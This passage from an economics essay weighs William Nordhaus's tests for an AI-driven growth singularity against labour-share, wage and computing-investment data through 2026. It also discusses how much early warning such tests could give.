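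Nordhaus's test counts all income that doesn't go to workers as capital income, which puts capital's share of business output at 47 percent. The economist Ray Perryman, in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, puts workers' share in 2001 at just over 64 percent, so capital's share has grown by about 0.44 percentage points a year since then. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, as Nordhaus calculated from data that ended in 2013. At the past year's pace of 0.8 points, it would get there in the late 2060s, but a single year is too short to establish a trend.

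Computers may have little to do with the fall in workers' share of income. It began in 2001, long before language models, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve (EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026)). Economists also blame weaker trade unions and globalisation. Perryman adds that about 10 cents of every dollar of income goes to taxes such as sales taxes and tariffs, which are not a return on capital, and 17 cents to replacing worn-out equipment. The equipment spending matters less here because Nordhaus's model counts output before subtracting wear and tear.

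Wages are a better check. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital takes a growing share of income while wages rise faster and faster, because better machines make each worker more productive. Real hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third. A rising capital share with nearly flat wages looks more like a loss of bargaining power than the start of the acceleration Nordhaus simulated, though it might also fit models in which machines replace some workers without making the rest more productive.

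Investment in computing has risen too, which is probably the best evidence for acceleration. The economist Jason Furman calculated that Americans invested about 4 percent of output in information equipment and software in the first half of 2025, and the share has very likely grown since. Total business investment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, five times as fast as the economy. This was the third double-digit rise in a row. Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* links the latest upward revision largely to AI.

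Companies are spending more on computing even though a dollar buys more of it each year. The leading AI supercomputers, for example, have risen in cost. This pattern is consistent with an elasticity above 1, which Nordhaus did not find in consumer spending as a whole.

But the companies are buying chips in the hope of future sales. For the share to keep rising, customers must eventually spend a larger part of their income on what the chips produce. Investors had similar hopes in the late 1990s, and information equipment later shrank as a share of capital. Economists quoted in the Head Topics report warn that investment may slow as investors examine AI companies' valuations more closely.

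### How early the warning would come

The main objection to such tests is that economic data would show an intelligence explosion only after it was under way. An AI company could go through one while its sales hardly changed, because algorithms still in the laboratory bring in no revenue. Economic statistics are also published late. For example, the Commerce Department's revision of growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent came nearly two months after the quarter ended.

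Nordhaus defends his tests by arguing that computing must take a large share of spending or production before the explosion, and that some of the tests check for this. The opening of the version he published in 2021, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, still concludes that the singularity is not near, and adds that the tests can give "early warning signs" of one. The haircut example supports him. If computing improves by 50 percent a year and nothing else improves, consumption can't grow by 20 percent a year until people spend about 45 percent of their income on computing. If they spend only 4 percent, computing adds just 1.6 percent a year to consumption.

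The length of the warning is less certain. Suppose computing starts at 1 percent of spending in the same example, with an elasticity of 2. After one year its share is 1.5 percent, and a straight line through those two points reaches 80 percent after 160 years. The share itself reaches 80 percent in under fifteen years, because it follows an S-curve that starts slowly. Nordhaus's straight line is more reasonable for capital as a whole, which already receives nearly half of income, but it could easily miss rapid growth in a small part of that capital, such as AI chips.

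A sudden jump in the rate of improvement would shorten the warning even more. If a sector with 4 percent of spending improved a thousandfold in one year and kept its share, consumption would grow by 32 percent, provided that statisticians measured the improvement correctly. The condition that computing must first take a large share of spending therefore holds only while computing improves at roughly its usual speed, which it would not do in an intelligence explosion as researchers describe it.

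The elasticity may also change. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from the data that production generates. Capital and labour complement each other at any given moment, but the machines improve until they can take over the tasks that people do. If the economy also keeps adding capital, output in this model becomes infinite at a finite date. An economist who measured the elasticity early on would find it below 1 and wrongly conclude that no explosion was possible.

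Past growth gives mixed evidence about such a change. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that the growth of the world economy sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output led to more people, capital and technology, and the larger population produced still more. Richer families later had fewer children, which broke the loop. If AI could do people's work, more output would again mean more workers, and the 150 years of steady growth would be a poor guide to later growth.

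In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant complains that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions, but still takes the results seriously because periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to last. On that reasoning, the slow growth of recent decades should push back the expected date of an explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.
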